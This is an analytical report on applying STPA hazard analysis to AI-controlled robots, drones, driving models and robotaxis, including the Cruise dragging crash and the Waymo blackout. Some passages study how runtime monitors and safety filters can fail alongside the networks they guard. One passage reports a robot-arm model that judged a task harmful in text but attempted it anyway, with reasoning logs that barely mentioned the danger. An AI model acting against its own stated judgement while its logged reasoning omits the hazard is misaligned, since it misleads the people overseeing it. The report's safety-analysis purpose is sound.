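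| Whether the estimated position is right | Keep the position error below 0.2 m in 99% of cases |
| How well the safety functions are working | Live indicators for the operator, and an investigation within 24 hours if one worsens by more than 5% |

The other four requirements set performance targets. The robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases, detect at least 98% of hazards, keep detecting people if one sensor fails, and make safety interventions that work at least 95% of the time.

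Acknowledgements would let the sender recover from a lost stop command if the interference was brief. With no acknowledgement, the sender would try at 0, 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, and know by 40 milliseconds that all four attempts had failed. But no number of repeats can guarantee delivery over a blocked channel, and Negri doesn't specify what should happen after the last attempt. The robot could stop by itself when it loses contact. An acknowledgement also confirms only that the message arrived, so the sender needs feedback about the robot's speed to know that it has stopped.

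The two-second limit for slowing down is too long when a person is close by. A robot that kept going at 2 metres a second until the last moment would travel 4 metres, and one that slowed steadily would travel 2.5 metres. Either could reach an unfamiliar object 2 metres away within the limit.

Negri also assigns this requirement to the cases in which the robot fails to slow near a person, but drift or unfamiliar input triggers it, not proximity. None of the eight requirements includes the speed limits from the hazard table, so a robot that correctly recognised a person could meet all eight and still pass that person at full speed, just outside its braking distance.

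The analysis has a similar gap for the case where the robot starts moving again too soon. Negri assigns this case to the requirement for 95% effective interventions, which doesn't specify when the robot may resume. A more direct constraint would forbid it to move again while a person is within the safety perimeter.

One live indicator is the share of hazards that the robot detects, but the robot cannot calculate this share without knowing which hazards it missed. It would need an independent check, such as a second sensor or human review of recordings. The alarm threshold is also loose. If detection declined steadily in line with the accuracy figures in the lighting scenario, it would fall below the required 98% after about three days but would take about ten weeks to decline by the 5% that triggers the alarm. The separate drift monitor might react sooner, but Negri doesn't say how sensitive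 it must be.

### The runtime supervisor

Negri's solution is a runtime monitor, the Runtime Safety Supervisor, which sits between the operator and the navigation controller. It has three parts. The monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and sensor problems. The state predictor runs a virtual model to predict risks. The decision engine can change the robot's operating mode, limit its speed or order an emergency stop, and handles acknowledgements. The operator gets live indicators and can override the system manually.

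The graduated responses improve on the baseline, which can only ignore a doubtful signal or halt the robot. The supervisor can slow the robot while the evidence is unclear, which reduces both the danger of missing a person and the downtime from needless stops.

But the supervisor is another controller with its own process model, and it can also fail. It might fail to slow the robot because the monitor doesn't flag an input as unfamiliar, or it might stop the robot where it blocks an exit. If the state predictor relies on the same perception network, it could miss the same worker in a yellow vest. All nine of Negri's unsafe control actions come from the baseline, so the next step should be to repeat the analysis with the supervisor in the diagram. Monitors placed around neural networks that steer vehicles directly should be analysed in the same way.

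### Eight requirements out of eight

Negri concludes that the new design satisfies all eight requirements and that preliminary validation demonstrates feasibility. At the time of the talk, however, the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month field trial with 120. "Satisfied" can therefore only mean that Negri has assigned part of the design to each requirement, and tests still have to show whether those parts work.

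Some of the assignments conflict with the scenarios. Negri credits the baseline with stopping within 100 milliseconds, although two scenarios have delays of 116 and 180 milliseconds. Negri also credits it with 98% hazard detection through extensive training, although accuracy falls to 91.7% in one scenario. The target for a robot with a failed sensor is at least 99% detection, higher than the 98% target for a robot with all its sensors working.

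The planned tests would leave some of the main scenarios untested. Ten robots cannot reproduce the delays that 50 cause, and a 30-day pilot is too short to show a drift that develops over three months. The field trial could cover both if enough robots shared a zone and the lighting changed. The initial simulation would have at least 10,000 scenarios, while the detection requirement calls for 50,000.

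A field trial without injuries would provide limited evidence about rare accidents. Running 120 robots around the clock for six months gives about 520,000 robot-hours, enough to rule out an injury rate above roughly one per 170,000 robot-hours with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million robots running continuously would injure about 140 people a day. The actual rate could be far lower, but the trial alone could not show that.

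The cross-references also contain mistakes, some of which hide gaps in the analysis. Negri links the lost stop command to the path planner's failure to change the route. Without this mistaken link, no scenario explains the failure to reroute, and only the general requirement for live indicators covers it. An outdated map therefore has no specific remedy. Negri also links the 116-millisecond delay to the constraint on restricted zones, but the delay concerns stopping distance.

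The summary matrix lists late and false perception under the restricted-zone hazard, although Negri's earlier list links both to contact with a worker. An engineer using the matrix to find the requirements that prevent such contact would therefore miss the one about detecting people after a sensor fails.

A formal review should catch such errors. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026), presented at the same workshop, describes an audit based on SAE J3307, a standard that defines what a team must do to claim a compliant STPA. Thomas and Young checked a government-funded project's hazards, control structures and scenarios, and the links between them. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero. The engineers were talented but lacked STPA training and an experienced facilitator. Thomas and Young also acknowledge that the standard appeared only in March 2025. Negri's analysis contains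 many of the elements they looked for, and correcting its links would take far less work than starting again.

### Standards and later developments

Negri also maps the supervisor to several safety standards, including ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. Two others deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that gives guidance rather than requirements. Negri expected a specification on the same subject, TS 22440, in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April.

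Part 1 of the specification will cover using safety functions without AI to protect a system that contains AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. This could fit the supervisor well, but Negri doesn't say whether its monitor and state predictor use learned models.

Negri linked the supervisor to six articles of the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act so that these articles no longer apply directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, becomes the main framework for AI with a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people.

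The European Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. The requirements must reflect all six articles on Negri's list, so much of the mapping could still be useful. industriAll Europe, a trade-union federation, objects that AI in machinery will lose the Act's automatic and strongest protections. EUROGIP says the change reorganises the obligations, but accepts that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

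Amazon does not appear to have published results from the pilot or the field trial by early December 2026. In June, Amazon announced a new version of Proteus, a warehouse robot that moves heavy carts. Employees will tell it in ordinary language what they need, and it will work out the priority, route and timing. Amazon was testing it in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Negri names no product, and Amazon's announcement contains nothing about a runtime supervisor, so the two projects may be unrelated. A robot like the new Proteus would still need a controller that turns an employee's words into a mission for the path planner, and Negri's diagram does not include one. An analyst would have to ask how that controller would detect that it had misinterpreted an instruction.

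## Learned controllers with no visible parts: a driving model and a drone

In Amazon's warehouse robot, a neural network detects people and ordinary software decides when to brake. In other machines the network makes that decision too, turning sensor readings directly into steering or motor commands. This is awkward for STPA, because a trained network has no control algorithm or process model that anyone can read. Whatever it has learned about roads or wind is spread across a very large number of numerical weights.

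The first three steps of STPA still work, because an analyst can draw the network as a single box and list the contexts in which braking would be dangerous without looking inside. The fourth step is harder, because the analyst has to explain why a network that received correct information still gave an unsafe command. Thomas offers two ways to do this. The quick way is to ask engineers who know the controller, which took less than 15 minutes in one project. The thorough way is to check each part of a general model of a controller, including its responsibilities, its interpretation of incoming signals, its process model and its decision rules. Either way should lead to something an engineer can change in the design of a brake computer, but engineers who trained a network usually can't explain why it gave a particular command, even though they can describe the training.

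Analysts can't inspect a pilot's process model either, and according to the *STPA Handbook*, control structures often include components with no executable model, such as humans. But a pilot follows written procedures and can answer questions afterwards. A hidden process model also makes missing feedback harder to spot, because analysts normally derive the feedback a controller needs from what its process model must contain.

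### A neural wingman inside a safety filter

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the system around a neural network without examining the network's internals. It studies a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash to find safety requirements before anyone built the system. In the test, a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft.

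The network's commands pass through a filter, a form of runtime monitor that the team calls run time assurance. The filter enforces rules such as keeping clear of the lead aircraft and staying inside the test range. Each rule becomes a function $h(x)$ of the aircraft's state $x$, which is positive while there is some safety margin left and zero at the limit. The filter then picks the command $u$ closest to the one the network wanted, subject to this condition for every rule:

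$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If $\alpha(h)$ were $0.5h$ per second, a wingman with 100 metres of margin could lose it at up to 50 metres per second, and one with 10 metres at up to 5. If the network's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. The margin must also depend on speed, because a wingman that is still at the minimum distance but closing fast can no longer avoid breaking the rule.

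Two more layers back up the filter. An envelope monitor hands control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as angle of attack, and the pilot can also take over at any time.

None of this requires knowing how the network decides, but the team's tables show where not knowing matters. Hobbs and colleagues list nine causes for an unsafe command from the filter, ranging from a faulty position report to a speed sent in feet per second when the receiver expects knots. The only cause they list for an unsafe command from the network is training that did not consider safety constraints. The project was mainly about the filter and the tables were work in progress, so some of this difference reflects where the team put its effort. Still, inadequate training would explain almost any bad command from a network, so listing it gives engineers little idea of where to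 look.

The filter can also fail together with the network. Both use the same report of the lead aircraft's position, so one wrong report could make both fail, just as Amazon's supervisor and perception network could both miss the same worker. The envelope monitor wouldn't catch the error because it only checks the wingman's own state. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to catch it by looking out of the window, but the wingman in the test stands in for an unmanned aircraft, which would have no safety pilot.

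The analysis also led the team to add several signals to the design. One would give the pilot the network's status and an "explanation of plan". An analyst would want this feedback most, but the main analysis does not explain how a network could produce it.

### A driving model divided into modules

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) try to look inside the learned model that controls a highway driving function. The function steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, and prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The model is "end-to-end", meaning that training adjusts the whole chain from sensor data to driving commands together.

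Some end-to-end models are a single undivided network. Others consist of modules that have defined interfaces and are trained jointly. Kou and colleagues cover only the modular kind. Their example has one module for perception, one for navigation, and one for predicting other vehicles' movements and planning the car's own.

The analysis starts with four losses: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and loss of users' trust. Six hazards can lead to them.

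| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| The car does not keep its correct position in the lane | All four |
| It comes too close to other road users | Injury, damage, lost trust |
| It follows an unreasonable trajectory | Violations or disruption, lost trust |
| It operates outside the conditions it was designed for | All four |
| It responds wrongly to traffic signals | All four |
| It fails to hand over control safely when the system degrades | Injury, damage, lost trust |

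The entry for unreasonable trajectories is odd, because in the worst case a car on such a trajectory hits someone.

Kou and colleagues then extend STPA in two ways. The first covers the model's whole life cycle, in five stages: gathering information about the scenes the model must handle, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. The developers appear in the diagram as controllers, and the analyst checks their decisions against the four types of unsafe control action. For example, developers who omit weaving traffic at highway ramps from the simulated scenes have failed to give a needed command. In the second, the analyst examines the model's modules and what passes between them.

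One of the unsafe control actions concerns the training of the perception module, which does not detect small obstacles such as debris or fallen cargo well enough. Kou and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few small obstacles, that people may have labelled them poorly, or that the network's design may be bad at picking out small moving objects. For the data problems, they recommend a dedicated dataset with labelling standards, and for the design problem, a network that processes images at several scales. These specific causes and fixes are much more useful to an engineer than "inadequate training". But the causes are hypotheses, since the team doesn't report counting the debris in a dataset or measuring how often a detector missed it.

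The entry also describes poor detection of debris, which is more a result of training than a command. For the planning module, it is missing feedback. The unsafe commands are the developers' decision to approve a dataset with too little debris and the car's failure to brake or steer around an object on the road. Listing these separately would show who can prevent the accident, and when.

Joint training may make the modules harder to interpret than they appear in the diagram. It adjusts the perception module to improve the car's final trajectory, so the module could learn to pass on values that help the planning module but don't quite match their labels in the interface. An analyst can inspect a value labelled "obstacle ahead" but would still need to test whether it tracks obstacles.

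The same interfaces matter for the runtime monitors that Kou and colleagues propose. These monitors track the car's motion, the quality of its perception and its planned trajectory, and their responses range from prompting the driver to take over to switching the system off. In a model with no internal divisions, the perception monitor would have no separate perception output to check.

### Whether UniSTPA finds more

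Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe control actions and write that most of them would remain undetected if an analyst used only ordinary STPA, which focuses on operation. This is their own judgement, and they report no separate STPA of the same driving function that would test it. Eleven of the 14 belong to stages before deployment, so an analysis restricted to operation would exclude them by definition.

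STPA doesn't require that restriction. Thomas's older diagram of causes includes flaws in how a controller's decision-making was created. An analyst who starts with "the car does not brake for debris" can trace the problem to poor perception, and from there to the training data. The comparison table in *UniSTPA* also places STPA in the later phases of development, whereas the *STPA Handbook* recommends starting before engineers make the main design decisions.

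The criticism more fairly describes what analysts usually do. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Most considered only operation after deployment, and none looked inside a component.

Qi and colleagues proposed much the same two extensions two years before *UniSTPA*, under the name DeepSTPA. They applied DeepSTPA to an emergency braking system controlled by a network trained through reinforcement learning. The unsafe control actions they describe range from a developer's incomplete reward function to a setting in one of the network's layers that makes it extract too little information. Kou and colleagues cite this work but omit it from their comparison table. They also write that all current methods treat deep learning models as "black boxes", but DeepSTPA doesn't.

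Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an STPA of emergency braking that other researchers had published, so the baseline was at least somewhat independent, but they did the rating themselves. They call the more comprehensive result "non-surprising", since a diagram with more control actions produces more unsafe control actions. The same reasoning applies to *UniSTPA*. They also rate DeepSTPA as more complex and more costly than STPA. A better test would give the same driving model to two teams, let the STPA team ask about training, and compare both lists with the faults later found on the road.

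The extra detail also has limits. A network's layers are visible in that anyone with access can list their sizes and settings. But an analyst may learn that a layer discards too much of the image and still not know which objects the car will miss.

### A delivery drone tested phase by phase

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, treat the network as a black box and run experiments on it instead of inspecting it. Their example is a simulated drone, modelled on a small quadcopter, that delivers a package through a forest. It has a laser scanner, GPS and motion sensors. It must fly no faster than 15 metres a second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver the package within half a metre of the target. The hazards are that it comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

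The team trained the network for 20 million time steps. They used one reward function for the whole mission so that the network could find strategies that span more than one phase. For the analysis, they tested it separately on three successive phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. In the obstacle test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point on the other side.

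The next step is to make the conditions worse in a systematic way. The method provides for three groups of disturbances:

- Sensors: random noise, a delay of up to five frames, or an obstruction covering up to half the field of view.
- Actuators: random noise, or a lag of up to five time steps.
- Environment: wind of up to 40 miles an hour (about 18 metres a second), fog, and moving obstacles.

The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of the trees, in the obstacle-avoidance phase.

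| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from their analysis that the network had too little experience of disturbances, so they added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level. They also changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to obstacles. Using the analysis to guide retraining is one of the method's main attractions, but they leave the results to future work, so it isn't yet clear that the retraining makes the drone safer.

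### Successful flights that broke the safety rule

With one tree and no wind, the drone completed the test every time, but it came closer to the tree than the minimum distance. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that this did not lead to a loss scenario. However, they list coming too close as their first hazard, and their first safety constraint forbids it. They still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, including wind of up to 4.5 metres a second. This departs from STPA's worst-case reasoning, in which a hazard counts even if no loss follows.

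The team also flew the windless test only 20 times. All 20 flights succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Robot arms can also complete a task successfully but unsafely. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for VLAs, a robot lifted a pot as instructed, but its arm passed through a zone that the test marked as dangerously hot. A check at the end would record a success. If the robot sent a success signal to a planner, the signal would be true but would contain no information about the heat.

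### Experiments in place of the control structure

Senczyszyn and colleagues chose to look for loss scenarios by experiment instead of by analysing the control structure. This makes sense because nobody could have predicted from a diagram that the success rate would fall from 95% to 55% when the wind doubled. The experiments also produce failure rates, which STPA doesn't provide, and engineers can use them to set limits on when the drone may fly.

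The team attributes the failures in wind mainly to commands of the wrong size, some too weak and some too strong. Thomas's classes of scenario would lead an analyst to separate three possible causes. The network may lack information about the wind, which would call for better sensing. It may have the information and respond badly, which would call for more training. Or it may respond as well as any controller could in wind that is too strong for the drone, which would call for a ban on flying in such wind. The third cause is plausible at 18 metres a second, which is faster than the drone is allowed to fly. The team's retraining mainly addresses the second.

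Drawing a control structure would have shown early on that none of the drone's listed sensors measures wind directly, so the network can detect wind only through its effect on the drone's movement. That may be enough, since human pilots of small drones often manage without a wind gauge, but an analyst would want to know whether it is before running millions of training steps.

A related weakness is that the table of unsafe control actions lists "obstacle avoidance" as a command that the network can withhold, give too late or give when no obstacle is there. The network outputs control signals throughout the flight, with no separate command for avoidance, and the analyst decides which signals count as avoiding something. Senczyszyn and colleagues partly acknowledge this and suggest that "Unsafe Agent Actions" might be a better term.

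Experiments also cover only the disturbances that someone thought to include. The team accepts that its tests may miss rare cases, that the simulation may differ from reality, and that the results show correlations without explaining the network's decisions. An ordinary STPA could help testers choose disturbances. For instance, if the diagram shows that one position estimate feeds both the drone's steering and its landing decision, testers have a reason to corrupt that estimate even if no one has seen it fail. Using the diagram to choose tests, then running them to measure the risks, seems better than relying on either method alone.

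### Learned skills and merged VLAs

A learned skill that picks up a cup poses much the same problem for the analyst as the drone. The analyst can work out when closing the gripper would be unsafe. The laboratory can test the skill with wet cups, delayed images and a partly blocked camera, and can limit the gripper's force with separate software. But nobody can read from the network whether it has detected that the cup is slipping. If a separate planner directs the skill, the analyst can at least read the planner's command and the success signal the skill returns.

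A VLA that merges planner and skill removes that boundary. Kou and colleagues' approach won't help much, because it needs modules with interfaces. An analyst could still divide the task into phases, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did, and test reaching, grasping and carrying separately. However, the analyst would be choosing those phases, and the network's behaviour might not change at the same points.

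The table shows what an analyst loses when designers merge the two layers and train the network to output nothing but motion.

| Information | With a separate planner and skills | With a merged VLA | Substitute from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot has chosen | In the planner's command | Hidden | See which object the arm approaches |
| Which step is under way | In the name of the skill | Hidden | Infer it from the movement |
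| Whether the last step worked | In the success signal, if it is accurate | Hidden | Check with a separate camera or force sensor |
| Why the robot stopped | In an error message, if the skill sends one | Hidden | Review the recordings afterwards |

Most of these substitutes reveal the robot's choice only after it has started to act. An observer can tell which object the arm is approaching only once the arm is moving. With a separate planner, a monitor could reject the command "pick up the knife" before the arm moved.

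Some VLAs also produce text, but this may not restore the missing feedback. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses SimLingo, a driving VLA that can comment on the traffic as it drives in a simulator. The paper uses HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment, rather than STPA. It lists five things the system should do, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and considers what happens if the system fails to do them in nine situations, such as reversing or overtaking.

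This analysis examines the VLA from the outside, which works quite well for a passenger's instructions. Yu and colleagues argue that earlier safety cases, including one that used STPA, don't address the hazards of driving by user instruction. But STPA can readily represent these hazards. The passenger is a controller above the VLA, and "reverse" is an unsafe command when a pedestrian is behind the car. Neither method can establish from the diagram whether the VLA's commentary reflects the process that controls the car.

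Some evidence suggests that such text can be a poor guide to danger. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a low-cost robot arm attempted a harmful task, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, in all 15 trials. It completed the task in four trials and failed in the others because of problems handling the objects. Answers in a separate text check did identify the danger, and one mentioned that children could cut themselves. But the logged reasoning mentioned the harm in only three of the program's 464 calls to the model, while 95% of the logs mentioned grasping. Nearly all the cautious sentences were about the robot's own movements. The logs contain notes and summaries, so they can't prove that the danger played no part in the model's computation. But an analyst who relied on them as a process model would have found almost nothing about the hazard.

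Designers could instead train a VLA to output a specific value that a monitor could check, such as whether it is holding the cup. But the value would be another output of the network, and the arm's movements might not depend on it. The "held" value could be right while the arm moved as if its gripper were empty, or the reverse. Engineers would need to compare the value with a force sensor's reading, and also change the grip deliberately to see whether the value and the movement respond together.

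Another option is to return to the 2022 arrangement and leave the network unchanged. *SafeLoop* (2026) does this for robot arms, using a component separate from the VLA to forecast hazards and start a recovery before they occur. Hobbs and colleagues could write their main rules as distances between aircraft or from a boundary, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a pan of hot oil is secure in a gripper. A safety layer for a kitchen robot would probably have to learn some of its judgements from data, so an analyst would have to explain a second network as well.

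## Two robotaxi failures: the Cruise crash and the San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver, but people are still above it in the control structure. Staff in a remote centre watch video from the car and advise it when its software can't determine what to do next. Managers decide how many cars run, and where. Two failures in San Francisco involved the interaction between the cars and these people. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove off with an injured woman underneath it before remote staff could respond. In December 2025, during a power cut, cars run by Alphabet's Waymo stood still in the road because remote staff were answering too slowly.

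### Nine seconds on 5th Street

Most public knowledge of the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned and released (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with its regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Parts of Exponent's text are redacted. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two accounts into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He advises readers to assume that both firms put Cruise in the best possible light.

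At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the way. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path.

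The Nissan hit her at almost 22 miles an hour, and its driver fled. The Cruise software had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own, so it did not prepare for the effects of a collision next to it. The impact threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car braked about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Koopman concludes from Exponent's figures that the car could have stopped just in time if it had braked at once. Exponent's own summary is less definite about whether the car could have avoided her.

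| Time after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper strikes her, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop the car |
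| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

It had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The manoeuvre could have gone on for 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

CAST, a sister method of STPA that uses the same kind of control structure, applies Leveson's accident model to accidents that have already happened. It has been used to analyze the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Nobody appears to have published a CAST or STPA analysis of the Cruise crash, so the mapping below is original. It relies on facts from the investigation and from Koopman's papers.

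| Controller | Commands | What it learned | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's managers and engineers | Run or ground the fleet; set the rules for after a crash | That there had been a collision, at first rated minor | News of the dragging, until early the next morning |
| Remote staff | Advise the car; keep it still | A short video of the impact, then pictures and sound from the car | Any chance to answer before the car moved |
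| Driving software | Brake, stay put or pull over | Object positions, a detected impact, wheel speeds, a map | Whether anyone was under the car |

In the unsafe control action, the driving software commands the car to pull over while a person is under it. It belongs to the "given" type, since pulling over is usually sensible after a collision.

Two values in the software's process model were false. One was the side of the car that had been hit, which the software inferred from the object's last known location before the impact. The woman was lying close to the bumper, where the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rules for a side impact required it to pull over to the outermost lane.

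The other false value was the car's position on the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the rule's requirement for a place to stop. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even with the wrong side recorded.

The software had also stopped identifying the woman as a pedestrian by the time of the impact. Exponent found that this made no difference to what the car did next, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. So the car drove off after hitting something its own rules counted as a possible person, even though someone struck by the side of a car can end up under a wheel. Better tracking would not remove this flaw, because it is in the control algorithm.

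Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As with the Mars lander, the parts worked as designed. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The wheel slip was also evidence that she was there, but the software treated it as a malfunction and stopped the car for that reason.

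Some people might conclude that robotaxis need a sensor underneath. Koopman replies in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that recognising the legs in the camera image would have been enough here. That's true of this crash, but a side camera would not help someone who was entirely under the car. His more general proposal is stronger: a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. As a safety constraint, this has the advantage that missing information keeps the car still. In the Cruise design, the software had lost the woman's position, and the routine that chose the next manoeuvre received "side impact" with nothing to indicate how poor the evidence was. (A robot skill's success signal can hide a failed grasp from a planner in the same way.)

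STPA might have caught this hazard beforehand, because its third step doesn't require anyone to predict the sequence of events, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical" and which would have been hard to foresee. An analyst only has to ask when "pull over" would be unsafe, and an early answer is "when a person is under the car", however the person got there. That answer is also easy to give in hindsight. Koopman points out that outsiders don't know whether Cruise had listed this risk and accepted it, or had never listed it.

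### What the remote staff saw, and who they told

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. They stepped in only when a car's software sent a request, and did not steer the cars or supervise them continuously. After the crash, the car sent a request but moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for the reply.

Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when about four seconds of dragging remained. The images seem to have reached them with a slight delay. Even an operator who understood the situation immediately could hardly have done much in that time. The timing shows that there was no human check after the collision, although a control structure diagram of the design would appear to include one, with an arrow up to the remote staff and an arrow down from them.

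It is still unclear what these operators understood. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the team about a week later and took notes. One operator had seen the woman land on the bonnet and had heard the bumps, and another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes support a weaker claim, because an operator could see a woman hit and a car pulling over without realising that she was underneath it. Quinn Emanuel never managed to interview the two operators, who had lost their jobs by then. An operator on shift that night told Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, that nobody from Cruise had ever asked them about it.

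The information then travelled slowly through the company:

- The car sent the remote centre a 3-second video and then a 14-second one. Both showed the impact and neither showed the dragging.
- Nobody at Cruise or its contractors appears to have called the emergency services. A bystander did, about two minutes after the crash.
- Cruise first rated the collision as minor, and raised the rating about two hours later.
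- A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. His instructions were to bring his phone in and not to upload the pictures to the usual channel, which he put down to the woman's privacy.
- The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system only notified staff once it had processed all the car's other data, at 6:28.

At 3:45 a.m., an engineer used data held at the remote centre to work out what had happened. By morning, more than 100 employees knew. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record.

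Regulators are controllers too, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend Cruise's permit. Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video instead of describing the crash. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. The diagram could accurately have included an arrow labelled "crash video", even though the DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency.

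### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) estimates that all of them had the defect. It states that the car in the 2 October crash would have stayed still with the updated software, but doesn't specify how. The update might only improve the car's estimate of the point of impact, or it might stop the car from moving after any collision that could involve a person, which would protect people even when the estimate was wrong.

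The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, also asked Cruise in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) whether remote assistance could link a detected collision to the particular person or vehicle involved. New collision-detection software would not settle that question, because it concerns feedback to a human controller. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation in January 2025, noting the recall and that Cruise had ceased operations.

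Koopman thinks a car that has crashed should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. He suspects that Cruise chose an immediate pull-over because the city had complained for months about its cars blocking traffic, though the investigation does not give this reason. Waiting can also block traffic, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco two years later.

### Cars that stood and waited

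On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle.

The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do, and may ask a remote operator to confirm this choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation rose sharply and formed a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars managed on their own at first and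 that the requests overloaded the system towards evening.

A queue like this can grow from a small shortfall in operator capacity. Waymo has not published the real figures, but suppose 20 operators take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 15 minutes, although each operator is working as fast as before.

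The overload also affected the emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. So outside reports of cars in the way took longest to reach Waymo when the most cars were in the way. Waymo later told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

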